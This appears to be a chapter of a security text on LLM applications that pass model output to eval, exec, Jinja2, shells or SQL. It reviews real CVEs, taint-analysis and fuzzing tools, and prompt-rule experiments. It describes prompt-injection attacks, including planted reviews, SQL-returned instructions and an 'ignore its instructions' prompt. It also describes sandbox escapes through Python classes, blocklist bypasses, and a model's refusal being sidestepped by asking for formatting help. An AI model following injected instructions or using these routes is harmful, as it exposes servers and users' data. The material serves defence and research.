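A script that a model saves to disk does harm only when a program runs it. Many applications instead run the model's text directly, through Python's eval, which computes a single expression, or exec, which runs whole statements. Liu and colleagues found their 20 framework vulnerabilities by using a tool named LLMSmith to trace paths from user input to calls like these (see the section on finding flaws).

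Some developers use eval as a shortcut to work out a sum, filter a list or read an argument, because Python can already do all of that. A small parser can replace eval here with almost no loss to users. Other products have to run generated code to give users what they want. For example, an analyst who asks for an unusual breakdown of a spreadsheet needs a program written for that question. The developer then has to assume that the code may be malicious and run it somewhere it can do little damage.

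### Calculators

Early language models were unreliable at arithmetic, so framework developers had the model write out the calculation and let ordinary software compute it. In LangChain's LLMMathChain, the model translated a question into Python code, and LangChain ran the code with exec. Nothing limited the code to arithmetic, so anyone who could steer the reply could run any Python on the server. This flaw is recorded as CVE-2023-29374. LangChain's developers later switched to NumExpr, a library for numerical expressions. But NumExpr itself used eval to read the expression, and its developers afterwards added a filter for suspicious text.

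The developers of LoLLMs, an interface that works with many models, tried to make its calculator safe by calling eval with Python's built-in functions removed, which left only names from the standard math module. Reiner (2024), in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, showed that an expression could still escape this restriction (CVE-2024-6982). Every value in Python is an object that links to its class. Through that class, an expression can reach the other classes the program has loaded, including one that imports modules, without calling a built-in function.

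Reiner, who works for the security company CyberArk, had more trouble with the model than with eval. OpenAI's model would not pass the harmful expression to the calculator when he asked for the result, and it refused to write the function call as JSON. It complied when he asked for help formatting some JSON. LoLLMs searched each reply for blocks in the format of a function call and ran any it found, so it ran the formatted example as a call.

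A calculator doesn't need eval. Python's ast module can parse an expression into a tree without running it, and a few lines of the developer's own code can compute the tree:

```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
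        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
        return OPS[type(node.op)](calculate(node.left), calculate(node.right))
    raise ValueError("only numbers and + - * / are allowed")

answer = calculate(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
```

The function accepts numbers and four operations and raises an error for anything else, so the developer doesn't have to foresee Reiner's trick. It even rejects -3 unless the developer adds negation, which Python parses as a separate operation. Adding powers is riskier, because the seven-character expression `9**9**9` has an answer with about 370 million digits, and one such question could stall the server. The developer should also limit the length of the text, because very deep nesting can crash the parser.

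### Tool arguments and table columns

vLLM is a server program that runs openly available models and returns their replies to applications. When a model requests a tool, vLLM has to find the request in the model's text and convert each argument to the right type, so that the characters "25" become a number. Version 0.10.0 included a parser for Qwen3-Coder, a model made by Alibaba. If the parser did not recognize an argument's type, it passed the argument to eval.

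This flaw, CVE-2025-9141, required three conditions, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. The server's operator had to turn on automatic tool calling and choose the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the tool's description had to leave the argument's type undefined or give an unknown one. An outsider might be able to meet the last condition. The application that sends the prompt usually also sends the tool descriptions, so a user with direct access to the server could probably choose the type.

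GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) describes the attacker as any authenticated user who can get the model to pass code as an argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important rather than critical because an attacker needs valid credentials. That reasoning is weaker when a public chatbot connects to the server with its own credentials. If one of the chatbot's tools had an untyped argument, someone without credentials might have exploited the flaw through the chat.

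The eval call ran while vLLM was still reading the reply, before any tool had started, so even a careful review of every tool in the application would have missed it. Version 0.10.1.1 fixes the flaw. Python's literal_eval is a suitable replacement because it converts text into numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries but refuses function calls.

Langroid, a Python framework for building agents, evaluated a larger piece of the model's output. Its LanceDocChatAgent answers questions about stored documents by having the model fill in a query plan. One field of the plan holds a calculation for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and Langroid passed that text to pandas.eval. In the attack that Ma and colleagues describe, the attacker gets the model to put a harmful expression in this field, which can run commands on the host (CVE-2025-46725).

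The pandas function allows attribute access and method calls, though it may have looked safe because it accepts a smaller language than Python. A strict schema would not have stopped the attack. The model could instead return the name of an operation, such as mean or sum, and the name of a column. The application could then check both against allowlists and do the calculation itself.

### CVE-2026-26030: a hotel search in Semantic Kernel

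Semantic Kernel had a flaw that is harder to spot, because the model supplied only a value. Microsoft demonstrated it with a hotel finder that gives the model a tool for searching by city. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the tool with "Paris". Semantic Kernel filters the records and then ranks the remaining ones by similarity to the request. For records held in memory, the default filter was a short Python function in text form. Semantic Kernel pasted the city into that text between quotation marks and used eval to turn the text into a function.

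This is the same flaw as in the surname example, with Python in place of SQL. The developers could have avoided it by comparing each record's city with the model's value in ordinary code, where the value never becomes part of a program.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the risk and had the framework check the filter before running it. The filter had to be a single function expression containing no names from a list of dangerous ones, and it ran without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers wrote a prompt that got past these restrictions and opened the Calculator on the computer hosting the agent. Their code was a valid function expression with the harmful part inside, and it used only names missing from the list. Removing the built-in functions made no difference because the code, like Reiner's, reached the operating system through Python's classes. The researchers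 also noticed that the check ignored attributes accessed with square brackets, but they did not need this gap.

An application was vulnerable if it used Semantic Kernel's search plugin with the in-memory store and the default filter, and an attacker could influence the agent's input. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package restricts filters to certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and literal values, and to listed function calls. The only bare name a filter may use is the one for the record being checked. The developers also kept a blocklist of dangerous attributes.

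GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) and the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030*, confirm the fixed version and advise against using the in-memory store in production. Both appeared in February and describe the flaw only as remote code execution in the filter. Developers did not learn that a prompt could trigger it until Microsoft's report in May. Updating doesn't show whether someone had already exploited the flaw, so Microsoft recommends looking for unexpected programs, such as command shells, that the agent's process started while the old version was installed.

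| Job | Application | What ran as code | Narrower replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | LangChain, LoLLMs | The whole sum | A parser that accepts only numbers and listed operations |
| Reading a tool argument | vLLM | An argument of unrecognized type | A parser for JSON or literal values, then a check against the schema |
| Calculating from a table | Langroid | A pandas expression | Operations and columns from an allowlist |
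| Filtering records | Semantic Kernel | A value pasted into a function's text | An ordinary comparison in the application's code |

### Replies rendered as templates

Jinja2 marks each gap in a template with double braces and computes whatever expression stands between them. The expression is usually a variable's name, but it can also be a sum or a method call. A developer can hand a model's reply to Jinja2 in two ways:

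```python
env.from_string("Dear {{ name }}, {{ note }}").render(name=name, note=reply)
env.from_string(reply).render()
```

Suppose a shop has a model write a short note for each order email. The first line inserts the note into the shop's own template, and Jinja2 copies it without evaluating any expressions in braces. The second line uses the note as the template, so Jinja2 evaluates every expression in it. If a planted product review led the model to include an expression, that expression could reach the operating system through Python's classes, as in the calculator example.

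Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case of server-side template injection in which an LLM application passed the model's response straight to Jinja2 and rendered it. The attacker prompted the model to ignore its instructions and use the application's template-filling component on text containing an expression, and the expression ran a command on the server.

This mistake is easy to make in LLM applications because prompts are templates too. If an agent revises its own prompt, or a developer adds an earlier reply to a prompt before filling in its variables, the model's output becomes part of the template. LangChain's loading functions now reject Jinja2 templates by default, which blocks one way this can happen. Developers who have to accept templates from outside can use a language that only substitutes values, such as Mustache. Jinja2 also has a sandboxed mode that blocks risky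 attributes, but its maintainers have had to fix several bypasses.

Inserting the model's reply into the template as a value prevents only template injection, so the application still has to encode it if the email is in HTML.

### CVE-2024-5565: chart code in Vanna.AI

Vanna.AI is a Python library that answers questions about a database by having a model write SQL, much like the job-board chatbot, and can draw the results as a chart. Researchers at the security company JFrog examined the library expecting to find an SQL injection, and found a route to remote code execution in the charting feature (*When Prompts Go Rogue*, 2024).

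Vanna generated charts by default. After running the query, it sent the model the user's question, the SQL and the result's column types, and asked for Python code for Plotly, a charting library. Vanna then ran that code with exec inside its own process.

The researchers first told the model to ignore its instructions and laugh. The model did, but Vanna tried to run its reply as SQL and the database reported a syntax error. The injected text therefore had to be part of a valid query. An SQL query can return a fixed string without reading any table, so the researchers asked for a query that returned an instruction to the model. The query ran without an error, and Vanna copied the query into the chart prompt. The model followed the instruction and added the researchers' line to the top of the chart code. When exec ran the code, that line listed the files in the current folder.

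Database permissions would not have helped much, because a read-only role allows a query that returns a string, and row-level security has no rows to filter. Tong Liu, the lead researcher behind LLMSmith, found the same flaw independently, and it is also tracked as CVE-2024-5826.

Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening installations. JFrog recommends checking the output and running the code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can access. Some frameworks now refuse to run generated code unless the developer enables this with a flag (see the section on flaws and features).

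Many charts don't need generated code, though. For a bar chart of monthly sales, the model can return a chart type and two column names as data, which the application can check. Plotly can also build a chart from a JSON description. An application could generate code only for charts that these options can't express, and run that code in a sandbox.

### CVE-2026-70477: a blocklist in Flowise

Flowise lets people build LLM applications by dragging components around a screen. Its CSV Agent answers questions about a spreadsheet saved as a CSV file. Corgea's *Flowise*, which reproduces the project's own advisory, describes how the vulnerable version handled a question:

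1. Flowise read the file and used pandas to collect the names and data types of its columns.
2. It put these into a prompt with the user's question and asked a model for Python code.
3. A validator compared the code with a list of forbidden text patterns, such as the names of dangerous functions.
4. If no pattern matched, Flowise ran the code in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs on WebAssembly.

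The code then had full access to the server's operating system, with the same rights as Flowise. An attacker who could send questions to the agent needed no account. In principle, planted text could also arrive through the spreadsheet, but only in a column heading, because the prompt contained no other cells.

Dre Cura, a researcher at Trend Micro, demonstrated eight ways to write code that passed the validator. According to the advisory, an attack through a prompt might take several attempts, depending on the model. An attacker with a Flowise account could avoid the model entirely by setting up an agent that used their own server in place of a model provider. The server would then return harmful code every time. Like the stored checkpoint, this flaw can be exploited with or without an LLM in the loop.

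The validator was a second attempt at protecting the CSV Agent. Before version 3.1.0, Flowise ran the model's code without proper sandboxing, according to the entry for CVE-2026-41264 by Rapid7, a security company. Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability program, published an advisory on that earlier flaw, *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), on June 24. Cura had already reported the validator's weakness on April 23, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which was not published until September 9. A developer who read the June advisory and updated to 3.1.0 would therefore still have been vulnerable.

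OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.5 and lists 3.1.3 as the fixed version. One field in the record gives 3.1.2 instead, but the record also lists 3.1.2 as affected, so 3.1.3 is the safer reading.

### Why blocklists fail

Flowise's validator searched the text of a program for forbidden words. A program can build a forbidden word while it runs, by joining two halves or converting numbers to letters, so the word never appears in the text. It can also give a dangerous function a new name and call it by that name.

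The validator and the interpreter could also treat the same text differently. Python treats certain look-alike Unicode characters in a name as ordinary letters. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Flowise package* describes code that used such characters to get past the validator, reopening flaws that Flowise had patched in its CSV and Airtable agents.

A harmless-looking function may also be dangerous. Flowise let account holders choose the pandas function that loads the spreadsheet and checked their choice against forbidden words. In CVE-2026-69256, described by Rapid7, the attacker chose the function that loads pickle files. Its name contained no forbidden word, but loading a pickle can run code, as with LangGraph's cache.

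Adding the missing words to the blocklist fixes only the known bypasses. A more thorough checker also has limits, because no program can decide for every possible program whether it will ever perform a given action. A checker can still be safe if it rejects whatever it can't verify. That works for Semantic Kernel's filter, where comparisons and a little arithmetic cover nearly everything a search needs, but in the CSV Agent it would reject a lot of legitimate pandas code.

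Shells have this problem too. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey by Adversa AI in which attackers could bypass the command filters of ten agents because the shell rewrites a command after the filter has checked it. An application that needs only one program can start it directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell interprets the text. The developer should still check the arguments, since a value that starts with a dash may act as an option.

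### What isolation contains

Isolation reduces the harm that generated code can do once it runs. It has to separate the code from the application, which rules out restrictions inside the same process. Flowise also used vm2, a library meant to confine JavaScript within a running program. A 2024 Flowise advisory, reproduced by the package database Ecosyste.ms, recommended removing vm2 and quoted its authors' statement that "fixing the vulnerability seems impossible". The advisory suggested isolated-vm, which gives the code its own separate instance of the JavaScript engine's memory.

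| Method | What it contains | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The application's memory. With limits, also crashes, endless loops and excessive memory use | Files and network connections open to the same user account, and inherited environment variables |
| Container | The code's view of files and other running programs | The operating system's kernel, the network by default, and any folder or credential the developer passes in |
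| WebAssembly runtime | Memory, files and network, except through functions the host provides | Whatever those functions can reach, and computing time unless the host limits it |
| Network limits | Contact with outside and internal services | Permitted destinations, and the application's own reply |

Running the code in a separate process is the smallest step. If the CSV Agent's code ran in its own process with a ten-second limit, an endless loop would end after ten seconds. But a new process normally inherits the environment variables, including any credentials in them, so the developer has to clear them. The developer also has to run the process under a user account with few rights, or the code can still read the application's files.

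A container gives the code its own file system and its own list of running programs. All containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine avoids sharing a kernel by running its own, but it uses more memory and usually starts more slowly. Code can also escape through something the developer added, such as the helper function in Semantic Kernel's download flaw, or a folder that the container can write to and the application loads files from.

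Pyodide runs Python in WebAssembly, a format for programs that run inside a restricted virtual machine and can reach the outside only through functions that the host program supplies. By default, however, Pyodide gives Python a bridge to JavaScript. Flowise ran the CSV Agent's code in Pyodide on a server under Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Rapid7 explains in its entry for CVE-2026-69264 that the bridge let Python code load Node's modules for handling files and starting programs. In a browser, the same bridge would give the code access to the web page, which may hold the user's login session but normally has no access to the server's files.

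That entry describes another way past the validator. The attacker, who needed permission to edit an agent, put harmful code in the CSV file field. Flowise pasted this field into its own startup script, which it never validated, and any visitor's question then triggered the code.

Network limits matter even when the code can't escape. Several pandas functions accept a URL in place of a file name. According to Rapid7, CVE-2026-73487 let attackers send out the dataset or contact internal services through functions that the validator allowed. The CSV Agent calculates with a file it already has, so a developer could block every connection. A coding agent may need to download software packages, and each site it can reach is a possible route for stolen data.

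Developers often trust services that accept connections only from their own computer, but an agent on that computer can connect to them too. Microsoft (2026) found this problem in a development version of AutoGen Studio, its tool for building agents, and fixed it before publishing the affected part on Python's public package index. It concluded that local services need authentication and isolation when an agent can both browse untrusted pages and connect to those services.

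None of these measures protects the data inside the sandbox from the person asking the question. If the CSV file holds every customer's orders, generated code can total them all and return the answer through the chat, even without network access. The application should therefore put only customer 42's rows into her sandbox and start a fresh one for the next customer so that no files carry over. Anything the sandbox returns is still model output. For example, Plotly can save a chart as a web page with scripts in it, so an application that shows such a page to users needs to isolate it from the rest of the site or ask the sandbox for a plain image instead.

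## Finding these flaws in source code and running agents

To find many of the flaws described so far, researchers read one product's code or attacked it by hand. Nobody can do that for the tens of thousands of LLM applications and MCP servers on GitHub, so several groups have built tools that search for a path from model output to a sink. Some tools use static analysis, which examines source code without running it, and others use dynamic analysis, which monitors the program as it runs.

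### Taint analysis on six lines of code

Suppose the job board has an ordinary search form and a chatbot, and this is the code behind them:

```python
city = form["city"]
query = "SELECT title FROM jobs WHERE city = '" + city + "'"
db.execute(query)
prompt = "Write an SQL query that answers: " + form["question"]
reply = model.generate(prompt)
db.execute(reply)
```

A taint analyser starts with a list of sources, which here includes the web form, and a list of sinks, which includes db.execute. It marks city as tainted on line 1. It treats any string joined to a tainted string as tainted, so it also marks query on line 2. Line 3 passes query to a sink, and the analyser reports the path. If the value had been a customer number and the developer had first converted it to an integer, a step called a sanitizer, the analyser would have removed the mark, because an integer can't carry SQL.

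Line 4 taints `prompt` in the same way. On line 5, the analyser must determine how the result of `generate` depends on its argument. For an ordinary function, it can analyse the code or use a summary written for a well-known library. But `generate` sends the prompt to another company's computer and returns the reply, so its code doesn't show how the two are related. Without a summary, a typical analyser treats the reply as clean and reports nothing on line 6, although that line is the more dangerous of the two database calls.

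*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains why no fixed summary fits an LLM call. If the prompt asks for a French translation of the user's text, the reply keeps the text's meaning. If it asks for a rating from 1 to 5, the reply reduces the text to one digit. If it asks for Python code, the reply turns the text into a program. The model may also ignore the text.

The simplest fix is to add the model call to the list of sources, so that every reply counts as tainted. This is the cautious rule from the first section, and it finds the flaw on line 6. It also raises false alarms, for example when the prompt is fixed text that no outsider can influence.

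### LLMSmith: from exec back to the user

In 2024, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with LLMSmith, a tool that looks for chains of function calls instead of tracking data. They count a function that a framework offers to application developers as a vulnerable API if it receives user input as a parameter, involves a model, and eventually executes code from either the model's response or the user's input. The last condition also covers code that never passed through a model. Of the 20 flaws they found, an attacker could trigger 17 with a prompt, two with a loaded file and one with a direct web request.

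LLMSmith works backwards from the sink:

1. It starts with a function that executes code, such as exec or eval.
2. It searches the framework's files for that function's name and builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, for the matching files only.
3. It finds the callers of the function and repeats the search for each of them.
4. It stops when it reaches a function that application developers use directly.

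The researchers then checked by hand whether an attacker's text could travel along each chain. Because LLMSmith skipped the data tracking, it could extract 51 chains from the 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, the general call-graph tool it builds on, found 13 when used alone and did not finish analysing LangChain, LlamaIndex or MetaGPT within an hour.

Of the 51 chains, 44 could lead to the execution of arbitrary code, so the false positive rate was 13.7%. LLMSmith traced all but 2.0% of the chains correctly. Most of the false positives were real chains that an attacker could not use, either because they did not control the text passed to exec or because the framework isolated the code, as Auto-GPT did by running it in a container. LLMSmith also failed to follow two of the eight indirect calls in these chains. The number of flaws it missed overall is unknown because there was no complete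 list to compare with.

Finding a chain in a framework does not show that an application built on it can be attacked, so Liu and colleagues collected 51 public applications (coincidentally the same as the number of chains). They had source code for 24, all of which used one of six vulnerable functions. They chose the other 27 from app markets and social networks, mainly because their descriptions resembled those of vulnerable applications.

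A chatbot that cannot run code may still invent a plausible result, making an attack look successful. LLMSmith therefore first prompted each application for answers that a model can hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string (a code computed from the text). Twenty applications answered the required two of three questions correctly. The researchers then ran code on 16 applications and injected SQL into one more. They could have taken lasting control of the server on 14 of the 16.

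The researchers picked applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so their result of 17 out of 51 is not an estimate of how many LLM applications are vulnerable. Only two of the other 34 had protective measures that blocked the attack, by running the generated code in the user's browser. Another 13 were broken, and 10 could not execute code. Access to source code also made a large difference, with attacks succeeding on 14 of the 24 applications whose code the researchers could read and on three of the other 27.

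### TaintP2X: the reply as a source

In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the cautious rule to Python programs and then tried to remove the false alarms. Their tool extends Pysa, an open-source taint analyser, and works in three stages.

TaintP2X first finds where model output enters the program. It has a list of 97 functions that call a model, 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries such as LangChain. Developers often wrap these calls in other functions, so TaintP2X uses a model to check, from the code around each call, whether the wrapper also returns model output. In the second stage, Pysa traces tainted data forwards from these sources and backwards from 236 sinks, and keeps the paths where the two searches meet. In the third stage, a model is used to review each path and discard it if the prompt is fixed or if a check along the way makes the data safe.

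Judging whether a check works is harder than noticing that one exists. In AnyNode, an add-on for the image tool ComfyUI, TaintP2X found a blocklist that stopped the usual function for opening files but not an equivalent one in another module. The coding tool gpt-engineer prepended its workspace folder to each path before resolving parent-directory steps (`..`), so the model could still name a file outside the folder. An analyser that accepted any check as a sanitizer would have passed both programs.

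The three stages contributed as follows when the researchers scanned 4,772 repositories, each with at least 50 stars on GitHub:

| Stages used | Paths reported | Genuine | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking from the listed functions | 218 | 79 | 139 |
| The same, plus wrapper functions | 263 | 95 | 168 |
| All stages, including pruning by a model | 114 | 78 | 36 |

With all stages, 32% of the 114 reported paths were false. The causes included functions that resembled model calls, program launches that involve no shell, and protections that take effect only while the program runs. Pruning removed 132 false alarms, but the number of genuine paths also fell from 95 to 78. That is a drop of 17, yet the paper reports only four genuine paths as lost. It also gives a total of 101 paths in 75 repositories, which matches neither the 114 reported paths nor the 78 genuine ones.

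The developers' responses are the most independent evidence. The researchers filed 40 issues, and developers confirmed seven flaws and had fixed five of them when the paper appeared. The other 33 reports may include both real flaws and mistakes, since open-source maintainers may not reply. The researchers did not report paths that were covered by an existing advisory, had little impact, or were in test and demonstration code.

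TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, and LLMSmith found 17. The comparison favors TaintP2X because 13 of the flaws involve SQL, files or web requests, which LLMSmith does not look for. On the 22 code-injection flaws, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17, so following the data brought little improvement for flaws that end in exec or eval. The main benefit of following the data was that the same method could cover other sinks. However, TaintP2X found only four of the seven SQL flaws, and it missed CVE-2024-8309, LangChain's Cypher flaw.

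### Which inputs can shape the reply

TaintP2X follows a model's reply to the sink. Xu and colleagues studied the step before, from the values a program inserts into a prompt to the reply. If the model does not use a value, an analyser need not follow it further.

To see what models do with such values, the researchers collected 4,154 Python files that call a model. They used GPT-5.2 to find the calls in each file and generate a realistic value for every variable in the prompt. They then sent the completed prompts to GPT-5.2, which produced 9,083 pairs of an inserted value and a reply.

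GPT-5.2 sorted the pairs using 24 labels. The labels describe how much of the value survives, from word-for-word copying through paraphrase and summary down to a single signal such as a score, or nothing. They also distinguish between forms of output such as prose, structured data and code, because a paraphrase is usually harmless in an email but may not be when it becomes an SQL query. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5.2's labels agreed well with those of two researchers (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

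Four of the labels let an analyser rule a value out. They apply when the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to do what the prompt asked, or refused on policy grounds. These labels covered 15.4% of the pairs, typically system prompts and configuration settings that left no trace in the reply.

For a security test, the researchers took 62 files that contained a sink and formed 353 pairs, each with an inserted value and a sink. Three reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could get content through the model to the sink. The methods differed in precision (the share of reported pairs that were genuine) and recall (the share of genuine pairs they reported). F1 combines the two into one score.

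| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every reply as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Rule out pairs by their labels only | 34.6% | 98.2% | 51.2% |
| Have a model judge the code, prompt and reply | 75.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Rule out pairs by label, then have a model judge the code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The labels alone barely improved on treating everything as tainted. They removed 41 of the 353 pairs, two of them wrongly. They show whether the model used a value, but not whether the program passes the reply to a sink, which most of the files did not do. The high score in the last row depends on the second model, Claude Opus 4.6, which read the code. The researchers did not test that step without the labels, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from them.

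These figures come from the first version, of March 2026. A revised version, which names the method PRISM, has 25 labels and 8,119 pairs. Its F1 on the 353 pairs fell to 81.7%, which is the figure to use. The score for a model working without labels also fell, to 62.8%, so the method still scores higher.

A bigger problem for security work is that the labels record what a model did with an ordinary value, while an attacker will choose an unusual one. A model that ignores a normal product review may follow instructions hidden in another, and a model that refuses a request today may be replaced by one that complies. Even in the test, attacker-controlled content could reach a sink in seven of the 49 pairs labeled as ignored. Ruling out values this way suits a developer who wants fewer warnings, but a reviewer who needs to know that no path exists should keep those values in the analysis.

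The same choice arises while an agent is running. Under the cautious rule, one untrusted email taints everything the model writes afterwards. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, calls this "taint explosion" and has developed a measure of how strongly a piece of the input influenced a given output. The measure is calculated from the model's internal workings, which customers of a hosted service usually can't access. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a method that passes on only the marks of inputs that influenced the reply. In an agent test, this gave a less restrictive mark than asking the model itself in more than 85% of cases, which is an improvement only if those marks are also correct.

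### Running the agent

A path in the source code does not show that a model would ever produce the harmful value. Dynamic tools test this by fuzzing, which means running a program on many inputs and looking for the ones that cause trouble. With an agent, the inputs are prompts.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (He et al., USENIX Security 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, an early tool of this kind. A model writes starting prompts suited to the application's functions. AgentFuzz runs them, uses feedback from each run to pick the promising ones, and alters those to get closer to a sink. He and colleagues evaluated it on 20 agent applications. TaintP2X's developers collected 35 known flaws, and AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of them, mostly flaws inside frameworks such as LangChain. Of the other 12, AgentFuzz found seven and TaintP2X found ten. A fuzzer has to install and start every program it tests, and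 it needs to send input through the program's ordinary interface, which a library does not have.

VIPER-MCP, the scanner that Sun and colleagues ran on almost 40,000 MCP server repositories, uses static analysis to decide where to aim and then runs the server:

1. CodeQL, a program that lets researchers search code with queries, finds paths from a tool's arguments to a listed sink that pass through no recognized check.
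2. Further queries identify the tool to which each path belongs. A server may offer many similar tools, and the attack works only if the agent calls the right one.
3. A model writes four differently worded requests for each path, and a test agent connected to the running server carries them out.
4. Monitoring code attached to the sinks records whether the value arrived and in what form.
5. A model scores how well each request did and revises the best one. It rewords the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, or changes the value if the agent chose the right tool but the value did not get through.

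Steps 3 to 5 repeat until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. In the scan, Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the run had an observable effect, such as a new file on the server. A model judged this from the monitoring code's record, so the agent's own claim of success was not enough.

The repetition matters because agents alter the values they pass on, as with lanhu_say's project number. In context-sync, a server with a Git tool, a path argument went into a shell command without any protection. The agent kept replacing the unusual characters in the path with harmless ones. It passed the value unchanged, and the command had a visible effect, only after eight rounds of rewording, so a single attempt would have missed the flaw. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers, but in only 77 when the researchers turned off the scoring that chooses which request to revise.

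VIPER-MCP reportedly missed the flaws in ten of 130 vulnerable servers, but this understates its miss rate because the tool itself had found the flaws in 67 of them. The researchers attribute the misses to types of flaw that the tool does not cover, such as SQL injection, so all ten should be among the 63 servers whose flaws other people had found, which would make the miss rate 16%. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two experts had judged free of such flaws. Two rival scanners, which judge a server mostly from its tool descriptions or its outward behavior, wrongly flagged 32 and 56 of them.

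The result also depends on which model writes the attacks. In a repeat of the test with smaller models, VIPER-MCP succeeded on 83 to 88 servers when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, whichever of five models acted as the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scanner succeeded on at most two, because the model refused to write attack prompts. A company that runs such a scanner should check for refusals before it trusts a clean result.

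### Reported paths and proven flaws

The tools use the word "found" for quite different things, so their totals are not comparable.

| Tool | What counts as a finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | A chain of calls from a framework's function to one that executes code, which researchers then check by hand | SQL, files, web requests, and some indirect calls |
| TaintP2X | A path in the code from a reply to a listed sink, which a model judges to be unprotected | Languages other than Python, code loaded or created at run time, and whether a model would produce the harmful value |
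| PRISM | A judgment that a value inserted in a prompt could reach a sink | Values that a model ignored in one test but might obey in another, and programs that feed one model's reply to the next |
| AgentFuzz | A prompt that drives a running application to a sink | Frameworks, and applications that it can't install and start |
| VIPER-MCP | An observable effect of a tool call by an agent | SQL and code injection, login and permission flaws, and servers that need outside services |

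A reported path can be a false alarm for reasons not visible in the code, such as the whole application running in a container, or it can be a real flaw that nobody has managed to trigger yet. A successful run shows that the attack is possible, at least with that model and server version, but a failed run proves little, as the Git example shows.

To decide which of 50 automated reports to read first, a maintainer needs proof that the flaws can be exploited. The people who assign CVE numbers need the same proof to keep mistakes out of their database. The developer of the six-line program doesn't need it, because line 6 runs whatever the model writes and restricting the database account takes less time than building a working attack.

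VIPER-MCP looks for paths within a single tool, so it can miss an attack that needs two. Suppose one tool saves a note and another reads the saved notes and puts them into a shell command. The second tool's dangerous text comes from storage, not from its arguments, so an analyser that starts from the arguments finds no path. According to Sun and colleagues, ChainFuzzer has a similar purpose for workflows that involve several tools.

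All the searches above also depend on someone listing the sinks. VIPER-MCP lists 274 functions for Python and 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript. Such lists cover the standard ways to run a command or open a file, but a tool will not report a path that ends in an unlisted function. Langroid's flaw, for example, ended in pandas.eval, not Python's own eval. The sink may also run before the listed source. In vLLM, eval ran before the application received the reply, so an analyser that starts tracking at the reply would miss it.

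A general list of sinks cannot include the functions that a company writes for itself. If a support agent calls the shop's own refund function with an order number from the model, an analyser treats it as an ordinary function that updates a record, although the developer knows that it pays out money. Pysa and CodeQL let developers add their own sinks, and the list for one application may be short, covering only the functions that make payments, send messages, delete records or change someone's permissions.

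## Where the check belongs: prompt, model, output or interpreter

The support agent that opens customers' attachments by name should open only the current ticket's files, and a developer can put that rule in four places. The prompt can state it. The developer can pick a model that resists injected instructions, or have a second model review each request. Ordinary code can inspect the name the model returned, for example by searching it for "..". The program can also check the name at the point where it opens the file, by resolving the path as the operating system would and refusing anything outside the ticket's folder.

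Most of the fixes described so far are checks at the point of effect. The general argument for putting them there has three premises:

1. Someone other than the developer can steer the model's output.
2. Many different texts have the same effect, and one word can be harmless in one text and harmful in another.
3. Only the component that acts on a text settles what the text does.

If all three premises hold, a rule in the prompt fails whenever the model follows the attacker's text instead, and a filter on the output fails whenever an attack uses wording the filter doesn't cover. A check at the interpreter (here, the database engine, file system, object loader or evaluator) restricts what the output can do. This argument is mostly right, but each premise has limits, and checks at the earlier layers can do some things that a check at the interpreter can't.

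### Can a prompt rule hold?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small concert website, to test server-side request forgery. Its assistant has one tool, which runs on the server, fetches a given web address and returns the response. The server also runs an administrative interface that can list and delete users. This interface accepts connections only from the server itself, so an outsider can't reach it directly, but the assistant's tool can.

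Four of the five attacks come directly through the chat. The attacker tries to find out which services are running on the machine, read the user records, delete something, or run an operation that returns an empty response and appears only in the server's log. In the fifth attack, the instruction is in a planted review, and an innocent user triggers it by asking about the event.

The researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. They then added a list of permitted address patterns and event names to the system prompt, with an instruction to refuse everything else.

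| Model | Direct attacks that worked, no rules (of 40) | Planted review, no rules (of 10) | Planted review, with rules (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 143 of 280 | 11 of 70 | 10 of 70 |

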